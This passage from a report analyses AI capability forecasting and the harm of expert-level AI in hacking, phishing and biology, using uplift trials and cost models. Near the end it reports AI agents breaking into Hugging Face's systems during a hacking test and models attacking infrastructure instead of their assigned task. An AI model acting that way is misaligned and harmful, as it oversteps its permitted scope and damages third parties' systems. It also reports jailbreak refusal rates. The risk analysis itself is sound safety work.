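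A second comparison uses the best AI available on 1 September 2026, for which the calculation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons in real work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

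One of the three objections Naam lists from critics is that the Epoch index might not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit, because METR's measurements in November imply a much smaller gap. METR found a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours, while the calculation gave almost the same length at 80%, a far higher standard. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one, as in the invented example earlier, METR's result implies an 80% horizon of roughly five and a half hours. That is still about 27 times OpenAI's internal figure, compared with 133 times under the calculation.

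Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic's models do much better in real work, the second comparison is between one company's best model and another company's ordinary work. The first comparison avoids this problem because it uses the same models on both sides, and it still shows a gap of more than thirtyfold.

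The remaining objection is that some real tasks are impossible. An employee might ask for something that nobody could do as described, or that requires a file the AI can't open. If 15% of tasks are like this, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope used earlier, that alone would make its 80% horizon five times shorter. If 20% were impossible, it would have to succeed at all the others, so its 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable it was.

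However, impossible tasks would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. Comparing real work with benchmarks at 50% success would therefore be a good way to find out how much of Naam's gap impossible tasks explain.

Differences in the human times could also explain some of the gap. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI and Google estimate times for their own engineers, who know the code well, the same task will have a much shorter human time. A task that takes one of those engineers 12 minutes might take a contractor an hour or more, most of it spent learning how the code works.

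Even so, a large gap probably remains, and METR's own research supports this. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also says its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Naam therefore disagrees more with the people who extend METR's line to ordinary jobs than with METR.

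*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares models with people more directly. The research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two highest scorers on its index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. By that standard, AI had not matched human workers, though METR found in the same month that models usually matched or beat skilled people on coding.

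It isn't clear which of these results is the better guide to hacking. Real networks are messy, nobody supplies clear instructions, and defenders may respond, which suggests that AI would do much worse than it does on AISI's exercises. But much of an experienced employee's advantage over AI comes from knowing the organisation, and most attackers are outsiders who have never seen the target's systems and have no colleagues there to ask. A fair test would give professional hackers and AI the same unfamiliar, defended network and the same deadline, then count how often each succeeded.

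## Can crossover dates be forecast from trend data?

Extending the trend in past AI scores until it reaches the human score gives a forecast crossover date. On ForecastBench, this method gave dates within about a month of the reported events. In hacking, however, AISI cut its estimate of the doubling time almost in half within three months, and the next two models were also well ahead of the new estimate.

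### When the gap closes in a straight line

If AI gains on the experts by about the same amount every year, the wait is

time left = gap / yearly gain

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds applied this method to ForecastBench in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. The best AI's Brier score had improved by 0.015, from 0.117 in October 2024 to 0.102 in October 2025, and was still 0.017 behind the superforecasters. At that rate, closing the gap would take another 1.13 years (0.017 ÷ 0.015), or nearly 14 months, until about the end of November 2026. They forecast November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

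The interval is almost two years wide because small errors in the scores become large errors in the slope. Suppose each of the two AI scores has a hypothetical standard error of 0.004. The gain between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.004, or about 0.006. The wait is about 10 months with a gain of 0.021 a year and about 23 months with a gain of 0.009. The slow case adds nine months to the wait and the fast case removes only four, because the wait is the remaining gap divided by the gain.

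The projection came out in January 2026, which was also the early end of its interval. A team that wanted to be ready in all but the earliest 2.5% of cases therefore had no lead time, although the central date was ten months away.

The forecast date also depends on the starting point. In their first projection, from October 2025, Bastani and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.016 a year. The leading model, GPT-4.5, was 0.020 behind the superforecasters. At that rate, counting from GPT-4.5's release in February 2025, the gap would close in May 2026, but they published a date of November 2026. Presumably they extended a line fitted through many models, and GPT-4.5 was ahead of that line. Its lead over the line could reflect faster progress or just luck, and starting from GPT-4.5 instead of the line makes the date six months earlier.

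### When the time horizon doubles

Time horizons have grown by doubling, so the wait depends on how many doublings remain:

time left = doubling time × log₂(target / present)

A time horizon must double about 5.3 times (log₂ 40) to grow from one hour to 40 hours, a working week. The table shows how long that would take at AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for hacking and at the newest estimate for software, from Kinniment and colleagues. The last column shows how far the date would move if the present horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the error that ErnestScribbler considered possible in METR's human times.

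| Doubling time | From 1 hour to 40 hours | Shift from a 2.3-fold error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (hacking, November 2025) | 43 months | 9.6 months |
| 4.7 months (hacking, February 2026) | 25 months | 5.6 months |
| 3.6 months (software, November 2026) | 19 months | 4.3 months |

A 2.3-fold error in the human times shifts a forecast by 1.2 doublings, however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time matters more the further away the target is. The difference between 4.7 and 3.6 months shifts the date by only about a month over one doubling, but after four or five doublings it matters as much as the 2.3-fold error. Researchers would therefore gain most from better human times when the target is close, but they need a better estimate of the doubling time when it is distant.

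### How the ForecastBench dates turned out

Bastani and colleagues also projected dates for each half of the benchmark, and the Forecasting Research Institute later reported what happened.

| Questions | Projected in October 2025 (95% interval) | Projected in January 2026 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 | AI "matched" superforecasters in May 2026 |
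| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 | An AI system ranked above them in July 2026 |
| Both | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 | Several systems "statistically indistinguishable" in July 2026 |

The reports in the last column describe different events. The projections are for the date when the two scores are equal. If AI ranks above the superforecasters, it has just passed that point, at least on the questions resolved so far. AI can become statistically indistinguishable from them much earlier, once the gap is too small for the test to detect. For example, if the gap had a standard error of 0.008, a one-sided test at the 5% level would not detect a gap below about 0.013. If the gap shrank by 0.015 a year, AI would get that close more than ten months before the scores met.

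July's announcement therefore doesn't show that AI reached overall parity four months ahead of the projection. Superforecasters were still at the top of the overall table at the time. The two January projections for separate question types were much more accurate than anyone could reasonably have expected. October's interval for dataset questions was 17 months wide, so even a sound method would come within a month of the event only about one time in five.

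The projection for market questions also moved by five months between October and January. Cassi's lead then came from a jump equal to more than a year of normal progress, so the projected date was nearly right even though progress hadn't followed the trend line. Models improved by 0.015 a year when they could see the market price and by 0.036 a year when they couldn't. The faster rate would close the same gap in less than half the time.

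The overall projection was later than the projection for either question type, probably because a different system led on each. In October 2025, o3 was best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was best on market questions, so no single system had both top scores.

### Doubling times that didn't last

AISI's November 2025 estimate that hacking horizons double every eight months would have predicted 2026 poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a hacking horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which would take until the start of 2029 at eight months each, or until September 2027 at 4.7 months each. But by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Six tasks are too few to establish an exact horizon, but both dates look far too late.

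AISI had tested its February estimate by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time changed very little. This test can show whether the trend depends on any one past model, but not how different the next model will be.

The software trend changed too. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Someone who fitted one line to the whole record would have expected much slower progress than occurred in 2025.

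Greenblatt's expectations were wrong in both directions. Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress, perhaps an eight-hour horizon at 50% success by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. Greenblatt then lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. But Greenblatt wrote in a 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were well above expectations and that Opus 4.6 exceeded them again.

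Cotra made a more specific forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a higher median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A doubling time of four months would have given about 37 hours, near the top of that range.

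Seven weeks later, Cotra abandoned the forecast. METR had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in at least some attempts. Cotra now guessed that AI's time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could be measured.

In November, however, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, very close to the forecast that Cotra had abandoned. This doesn't settle which forecast was better, because METR had changed the tasks. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of nearly eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimate. The two horizons evidently shouldn't be plotted on the same trend line, because the new tasks were harder and the February figure was very uncertain.

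An informal poll of METR staff, quoted on the prediction-market page *Best AI time horizon by August 2026*, looks good by the same measure. On average, the staff gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 answered the second.

Some forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred. AI 2027, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress, assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario's curve implied a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and the record in April 2026 was still 1.5 hours. Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found in their own work.

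### Why trends break

The same data can fit several curves that forecast different dates. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results. The straight line represented steady doubling, the quadratic and the power law allowed growth to speed up, and the fourth curve levelled off. All four fitted the past about equally well, but they gave very different dates for reaching a 50% horizon of one month or 125 years, a length that one group of forecasters associates with fully automated coding.

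| Curve | One month (95% interval) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

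The choice between steady doubling and a quadratic curve moves the first date by ten months and the second by two and a half years. Each interval is calculated as if its own curve were right, so none of them includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The reanalysis also treats the human times as exact, which makes every interval too narrow.

The trend could speed up or slow down. Cotra points out that people can usually divide a project that takes months into smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might be able to keep working on projects of any size, and the horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task. The pace could also fall back, because some recent progress came from companies spending far more on reinforcement learning, and they can't keep multiplying that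 spending forever.

A change in training method is especially hard to forecast from past scores. AISI starts its trend in late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody could have estimated from earlier data how much they would help. Choosing a new starting point afterwards improves the fit but leaves fewer models from which to estimate the new slope. Hoxhunt's switch from a single prompt to a purpose-built phishing agent was a similar break.

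#### Ceilings and scales

Growth in a score that can't exceed 100% has to slow eventually. Suppose an AI's success rate rises from 50% to 73% in a year, and experts succeed 95% of the time. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, the AI closes the remaining 22 points in just under a year. If the rate follows an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the odds of success grow by the same factor each year, closing the gap takes nearly two years. Both curves fit the two results perfectly. Forecasting has a similar limit, because nobody can predict chance, and Bastani and colleagues caution that the last stretch might be the hardest.

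The choice of scale also affects the forecast. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that on any measure of AI ability, an extra point represents more improvement at some scores than at others. This matters more for predicting a crossover than for detecting one. If AI scores higher than experts on one scale, it will still do so after any conversion that preserves the order of scores. But a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another, so a straight-line forecast can give a different date on each.

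For example, a linear projection from ForecastBench's January figures gives a crossover 13.6 months after October 2025 using Brier scores, and 14.7 months after when the same three scores are converted to the Brier Index. The two dates are close because the gap between AI and human experts was small. For phishing, where the gap was larger, the projected date shifted by about six months depending on whether click rates were compared as a ratio or a difference.

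Human working time has uneven steps too, such as the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between two and 30 minutes. Horizons should grow unusually fast while models cross that stretch and then slow down. The software trend instead sped up in 2025, after the best models had passed 30 minutes, so the flat stretch can't explain that acceleration.

#### A test that fills up or changes

When a test is saturated, researchers have to add harder tasks, which can make new results hard to compare with the earlier trend. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added much longer tasks than the original set had, along with more open-ended ones. Unless some models are tested on both versions, researchers can't tell whether a fall in the growth rate comes from the models or from the new tasks.

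ForecastBench's adjustment for difficulty can also change the superforecaster score that models have to match. That score was 0.081 in the October 2025 projection and about 0.085 in January. If models improve by 0.015 a year, that change alone shifts the projected crossover date by about three months.

### Trends against expert judgement

Surveys show what people expected when they didn't have to extrapolate a trend line. The Forecasting Research Institute ran most of the useful ones. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey about virology, and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers METR's time horizons. Good Judgment reports a survey about ForecastBench. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares forecasts with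 the result of the eight-week laboratory trial.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, experts and the public, February 2026 | AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2028, 2030 and 2033 | Likely parity by July 2026 |
| 46 experts and 22 top forecasters | AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a written test | After 2030 | o3 matched them by April 2025 |
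| Experts and superforecasters, April to May 2026 | Longest METR horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 and 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| 77 experts and superforecasters, 2025 | Novices with AI who complete the core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% |

On ForecastBench, the trend projection did better than the survey. The institute had already published its November 2026 projection twice before it released the survey, so respondents could have known about it. Some thought the last part of the gap would be especially hard to close, and one called it "brutally hard". Beating a score is a stricter criterion than likely parity, so the forecasts of 2028 aren't certain to be wrong, but an AI system was already ahead on market questions by July.

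Well-known commentators disagreed even more. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Bastani and colleagues agreed with Cowen on the basis of their trend, and were right.

When the time-horizon survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. AISI had estimated that horizons at that success rate in METR's results were doubling every 4.2 months, which implies two more doublings, to six hours, by the end of the year. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours by then, which implies a doubling time of about seven months and matches METR's original estimate from 2025. Experts may have been using an old trend or expecting a slowdown. A preview of Mythos nearly reached the median forecast 18 days after the survey opened.

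The median expert expected AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If that horizon doubled every 4.2 months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

The virology forecast was the least accurate, but respondents had no trend to consult because nobody had yet compared AI with teams of virologists on this test. SecureBio was itself surprised to find that AI had begun to surpass individual experts a year before anyone checked. Part of the respondents' error was therefore about what AI could already do, and a single test of the models then available might have helped them more than a better forecasting method.

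Early predictions about persuasion are harder to score. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that AI wouldn't do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests, but they didn't give a date or say what margin would prove them wrong. AI's win over professional fundraisers is some evidence against the prediction, but giving a few pence to charity is only slightly against the donor's interests.

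#### Do the errors lean one way?

Since the middle of 2025, most forecasts of AI test scores have underestimated progress, though those from early 2025 that assumed a sharp acceleration overestimated it. Forecasts of how much AI would help people in practice were too high. For the laboratory trial, virologists predicted that 40% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks, and superforecasters predicted 16%, which was still three times the actual figure.

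Forecasts also seem too slow partly because that kind of error can be detected sooner. If someone predicts an event for 2035 and it happens earlier, the forecast was clearly too slow, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2035. The virology survey covered thirteen AI capabilities, most of which experts expected between 2030 and 2040. The institute reported that AI had reached one and probably a second. Those two already count as underestimates of AI progress, while any overestimates among the other eleven can't be identified for years. A fair record would include only forecasts whose target dates have passed, or score the probabilities people gave for each year.

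There is little evidence that subject experts are better than skilled generalists at these forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial more accurately, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

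For a test with a steady record, the recent trend is probably the best starting point, with a much wider interval than the statistical fit suggests. Judgement is most useful for deciding whether the test will keep measuring the same thing and whether training has changed. Cotra combined trend and judgement in January by starting with the long-run trend and adjusting it upward. It isn't clear that abandoning that forecast in March was an improvement.

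### What a forecast has to fix in advance

A forecast is easy to defend afterwards if its author can choose between "indistinguishable" and "ranked above" once the results are in. Here is an invented forecast that avoids this:

"There is a 60% chance that the ten-bot team will score above the professional team in Metaculus's January to April 2027 season."

The forecast specifies the humans, the AI, the event, a deadline and a probability. Metaculus would choose the ten bots by its usual method, so nobody could pick the luckiest ones afterwards. A forecast of parity also needs a margin. A hacking forecast would also have to fix the AI's computing budget.

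The forecaster should also say what happens if the test changes. One sensible rule is to run some old tasks alongside the new ones, so that the same models have scores on both. If the old test saturates before the deadline, the forecaster can use those scores to convert the target to the new test, or void the forecast under a rule written beforehand.

Before seeing new results, the forecaster should also record which models are in the trend, where the trend starts, which scale it uses, and whether the forecast extends from the leading model or from the fitted line. Running the same method on older data is a useful check. For example, the forecaster could fit the trend using only results available at the end of 2024 and see how well it predicts 2025. If the method misses the acceleration in that test, its current forecast needs a wider interval.

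The early end of that interval determines how much warning a forecast gives. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and must be ready when AI reaches a 40-hour horizon, and the measured horizon is 10 hours. That leaves two doublings, or 9.4 months at a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the doubling time is really 3.6 months, only 7.2 months remain. If the true horizon is also 2.3 times the measured one, less than three months remain, so work on the safeguard should already have started.

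## Does matching an expert make a task more dangerous?

A forecast of when AI will reach expert level helps people plan safeguards only if the danger rises at about that time. On the harm view, the danger often doesn't rise then, because uplift and cost matter more than whether AI matches an expert. Evidence from hacking and biology mostly supports this view.

### How a trial measures uplift

Researchers measure uplift by randomly assigning people to do the same tasks with or without AI. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call these experiments human uplift studies in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. Because chance decides who gets the AI, the two groups should be about equally skilled. If one group then does much better, the AI is probably the reason.

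Comparisons without random assignment are much harder to interpret. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a hacking contest in November 2025. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams across all active participants, but only 1.7 times among teams that solved at least one challenge. Much of the larger gap therefore seems to come from human-only teams that solved nothing, perhaps because they barely tried. Teams also chose whether to use AI, and keener teams may have been more likely to do so.

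AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of hacking with and without AI, which lasted from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Half could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half worked without AI. Participants attempted three practice attacks, each with a series of steps covering the attack from start to finish.

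On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. Most differences were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence of uplift as limited.

The trial was too small to rule out a large benefit for novices. If p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is about

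n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If 20% of novices succeeded without AI and 38% with it, the trial would need about 96 novices in each group, or 192 in total, to detect the difference. RAND had only 157 participants across all skill levels.

Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast as those without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either. The comparison also isn't fully random, because it leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, they probably lowered the AI group's average speed, so the true gain could be larger.

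Contest data suggest that AI widens differences in skill, whereas a bigger effect among novices would mean that it narrows them. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports that experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents while less skilled teams did worse. RAND's result is more trustworthy on this point because it used random assignment, though RAND tested chatbots and the contest teams used agents.

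### Why help with most of a task may not be enough

In RAND's trial, AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to carry on. The eight-week laboratory trial had a similar pattern. Few novices finished with or without AI, but Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped them progress through the intermediate steps.

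A hypothetical five-step attack shows how this can happen. A novice has a 50% chance of succeeding at each of the first four steps and a 5% chance at the last, so the chance of completing the attack is 0.5⁴ × 0.05, or about 0.3%. An AI that raises the chance at each of the first four steps to 95% raises the overall chance to only 4%. If a later model also raises the chance at the last step to 95%, the overall chance rises to 77%. A trial of the earlier model would probably find no significant uplift, even though that model had made four of the five steps much easier.

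In RAND's follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues found a jump of roughly this kind when they gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs itself instead of only giving advice. Using models available by April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, while people with chatbots had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only a little, when a process got stuck.

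The follow-up didn't include any novices, and Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would find installing the agent daunting. In one case, a model also saved time and money by building on what another model had already done to the target. But a person had so little left to do that novices could probably have got similar results.

RAND published the mostly negative results of its trial on 28 May 2026. By then, AI agents could already solve every task in the trial, so anyone who read only those results would have had a badly outdated idea of the risk.

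Neither RAND study compared AI with expert hackers. If an expert could have solved the same challenges in twenty minutes, there was no crossover in speed, but novices still gained an ability they had lacked. A crossover can also happen without much uplift, as with the virology test. On eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory trial found no comparable gain, probably because a chatbot can't do the physical work.

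### When a less skilled attacker is cheaper

An attacker who can try many targets may care less about the success rate than about the cost of each success, which is

cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success

Suppose that an expert's attempt costs $30 and succeeds 54% of the time, so each success costs about $56. An automated attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs 50 cents. The AI succeeds much less often than the expert but is more than 100 times cheaper per success. It would be cheaper at any success rate above about 0.18%, so in this example AI would become cheaper than the expert long before it matched the expert's skill.

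If each failure also costs the attacker f, for example by alerting defenders, the formula becomes

cost per success = [cost per attempt + (1 − chance of success) × f] / chance of success

With the same figures, the expert becomes cheaper once f exceeds about $17.50. A value that high is unlikely for a mass email, where one more person deleting the message makes little difference, but much more likely for a break-in at a particular bank, where a single failure could end the operation.

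In a post about entering its AI in hacking contests, Anthropic cites research suggesting that cheaper models and lower skill requirements will together transform the economics of cyberattacks. The most detailed estimates so far are for phishing.

### What the phishing estimates assume

In the small phishing trial, AI and expert emails both had click rates of about 54%. Heiding and colleagues used the results to estimate an attacker's profit per hour:

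profit per hour = (p × q × m − C) / t − w

Here p is the click rate, q the share of clicks that earn money, m the payoff, C the cost of sending each email, t the hours spent on it and w the hourly wage the attacker gives up. The value of m, $136, comes from an industry estimate. The table uses the middle value of q, 2.35%, which comes from legitimate marketing.

| | Human expert | Fully automated AI |
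|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Other costs per email | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Profit per hour at the average US wage ($34.55) | −$31.10 | $65.70 |
| Profit per hour at the global average wage ($2.25) | $1.20 | $98.00 |

The AI earns far more per hour than the experts, even though it is no better at getting clicks. If the assumptions are right, this strongly supports the harm view. Heiding and colleagues tried three values of q at each of two wages. AI made a profit in five of the six cases, and experts made a profit in two, both at the lower wage.

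However, the human figures use the click rate from a single expert-written email sent to 24 people, but count half an hour of work for each recipient. Dividing that half hour among all 24 gives 75 seconds each, which changes the expert's result at the US wage from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $48. AI would still be ahead, but by much less. Its advantage should grow with larger and more varied audiences, because Heiding and colleagues doubt that one shared email would work well for such groups.

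The profits also depend heavily on the click rate. With the 2.78% click rate of Hoxhunt's AI emails, the same formula gives the AI a profit of about 8 cents an hour at the global wage, down from $98. The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues say this omission probably makes phishing look too profitable.

An attacker also has to build the tool, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would take 260 hours at $62 an hour, or $16,120. At the global wage, the attacker would recover this after 2,832 emails with the high value of q, 9,878 with the middle value and 45,860 with the low one. The researchers add that AI beats human experts for groups of around 5,000 people, whatever the value of q, but their own inputs don't seem to support this. At the global wage, AI saves only about $1.05 per email compared with an expert, so it would take more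 than 15,000 emails to cover the cost of the tool. At the US wage it would take fewer than 1,000, though an expert would lose money on phishing at that wage.

The development cost is probably much lower now that AI writes so much software. That would make the cost crossover come sooner even if the emails got no better.

### Should researchers test people and AI together?

Uplift trials test a person working with AI, and some researchers want this to be standard in other AI tests. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. They argue that such tests can be harder and more realistic than testing AI alone, and can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they mainly want to discourage AI that replaces workers, but the method also suits tests for misuse.

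Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real software problems and comparing four conditions: people alone, AI alone, people and AI working at the same time, and people and AI taking turns. The comparison could show whether a weak result comes from the AI or from how people use it. They also cite research showing that improving an AI's accuracy when it works alone can make a human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will be wrong.

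These studies are slow and expensive. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that many AI teams have little experience designing experiments and that nobody yet has a trusted way to simulate human users.

Testing AI alone is enough when the person adds little. In the phishing trial, having a person check and edit the AI's emails took an average of 2 minutes 41 seconds per email and raised the click rate by only about 2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heiding and colleagues found full automation more profitable at every wage and value of q they tried. RAND's agents also needed almost no help. For tasks like these, a trial with novices might mostly measure whether the novices could install the software.

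Some dangerous AI behaviour doesn't involve a malicious person. In 2026, AI agents taking an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes later tests of whether models would attack surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to in 56% of the tests, while the newer Astra never did. An uplift trial can't measure this risk, because there is no human attacker to compare with and without AI.

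### From a test score to harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) divides AI's effect on harm among four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 skilled attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $20,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $1 million a year. An AI that doubles their success rate raises the expected harm to $2 million. An AI that doesn't help them, but lets 900 novices make 10 attempts each with a 2% success rate, raises it to $4.6 million. The second AI adds more harm even though the novices succeed less than half as often as the skilled attackers.

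The paper first uses threat data, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who barely use AI. It then estimates how the factors change as AI scores on hacking benchmarks rise, with security experts making those estimates for one scenario. This makes the assumptions visible, but converting a score into a number of attackers still depends heavily on judgement.

Access to a model affects the number of attackers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest risk level for hacking. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached that level. In tests led by experts, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI planned to offer the most advanced hacking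 abilities only to a small group of testers at first, then more widely for defence.

Everyone else would get a version that refuses more. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests that tried to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones give OpenAI's monitoring more chances to catch the user. In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. So refusals can slow people down without stopping them, and the uplift RAND measured already includes their effect.

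Defences and detection lower an attack's chance of success, and AI can improve both. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with AI costs $3 to $9, and think most models already save more than they cost. That depends on how much phishing a company receives. If one email in 100 is phishing, screening costs 30 to 90 cents per phishing email. At the trial's 54% click rate, with the same payoff and middle value of q, each phishing email would cost victims about $1.72 on average without screening, so screening is worth it. At Hoxhunt's 2.78%, the expected loss is about 9 cents, which is less than screening costs, though a company could lose far more from a break-in than the $136 that an attacker makes.

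Finding a software flaw can help attackers or defenders. Astra found two flaws during testing, and OpenAI is reporting them to the people who maintain the software so they can fix them. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* says the Government Cyber Coordination Centre is exploring how to use the most advanced models to defend public services. The tests with active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues want would measure some of this benefit to defenders, but they would be more expensive and their results would depend on the defenders' skill.

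The damage from each success varies too. For example, most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades within months, so winning a debate against a champion may do little lasting harm. Someone who steals a password still has to turn it into money, and someone with expert advice on virology still needs a laboratory and the skill to work in one.

### What safety frameworks use as thresholds

AI companies have to turn these considerations into rules about when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of risk. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

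| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human intervention |
| Hacking | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new attacks from a high-level goal |
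| AI research | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The thresholds for biology, chemistry and hacking depend on whom the AI helps, how far it lets attacks scale and whether it needs a person, not on whether it scores as well as an expert. This is close to the harm view. Only the thresholds for AI research compare AI with skilled workers, and AI can also meet the Critical one through speed alone.

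The framework still uses fixed baselines. It compares what novices can do now with what they could do using 2021 tools, and the current pace of AI research with its pace in 2024. An old baseline is useful in a safety rule because, if a company compared each model only with the previous one, small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model appearing to add much.

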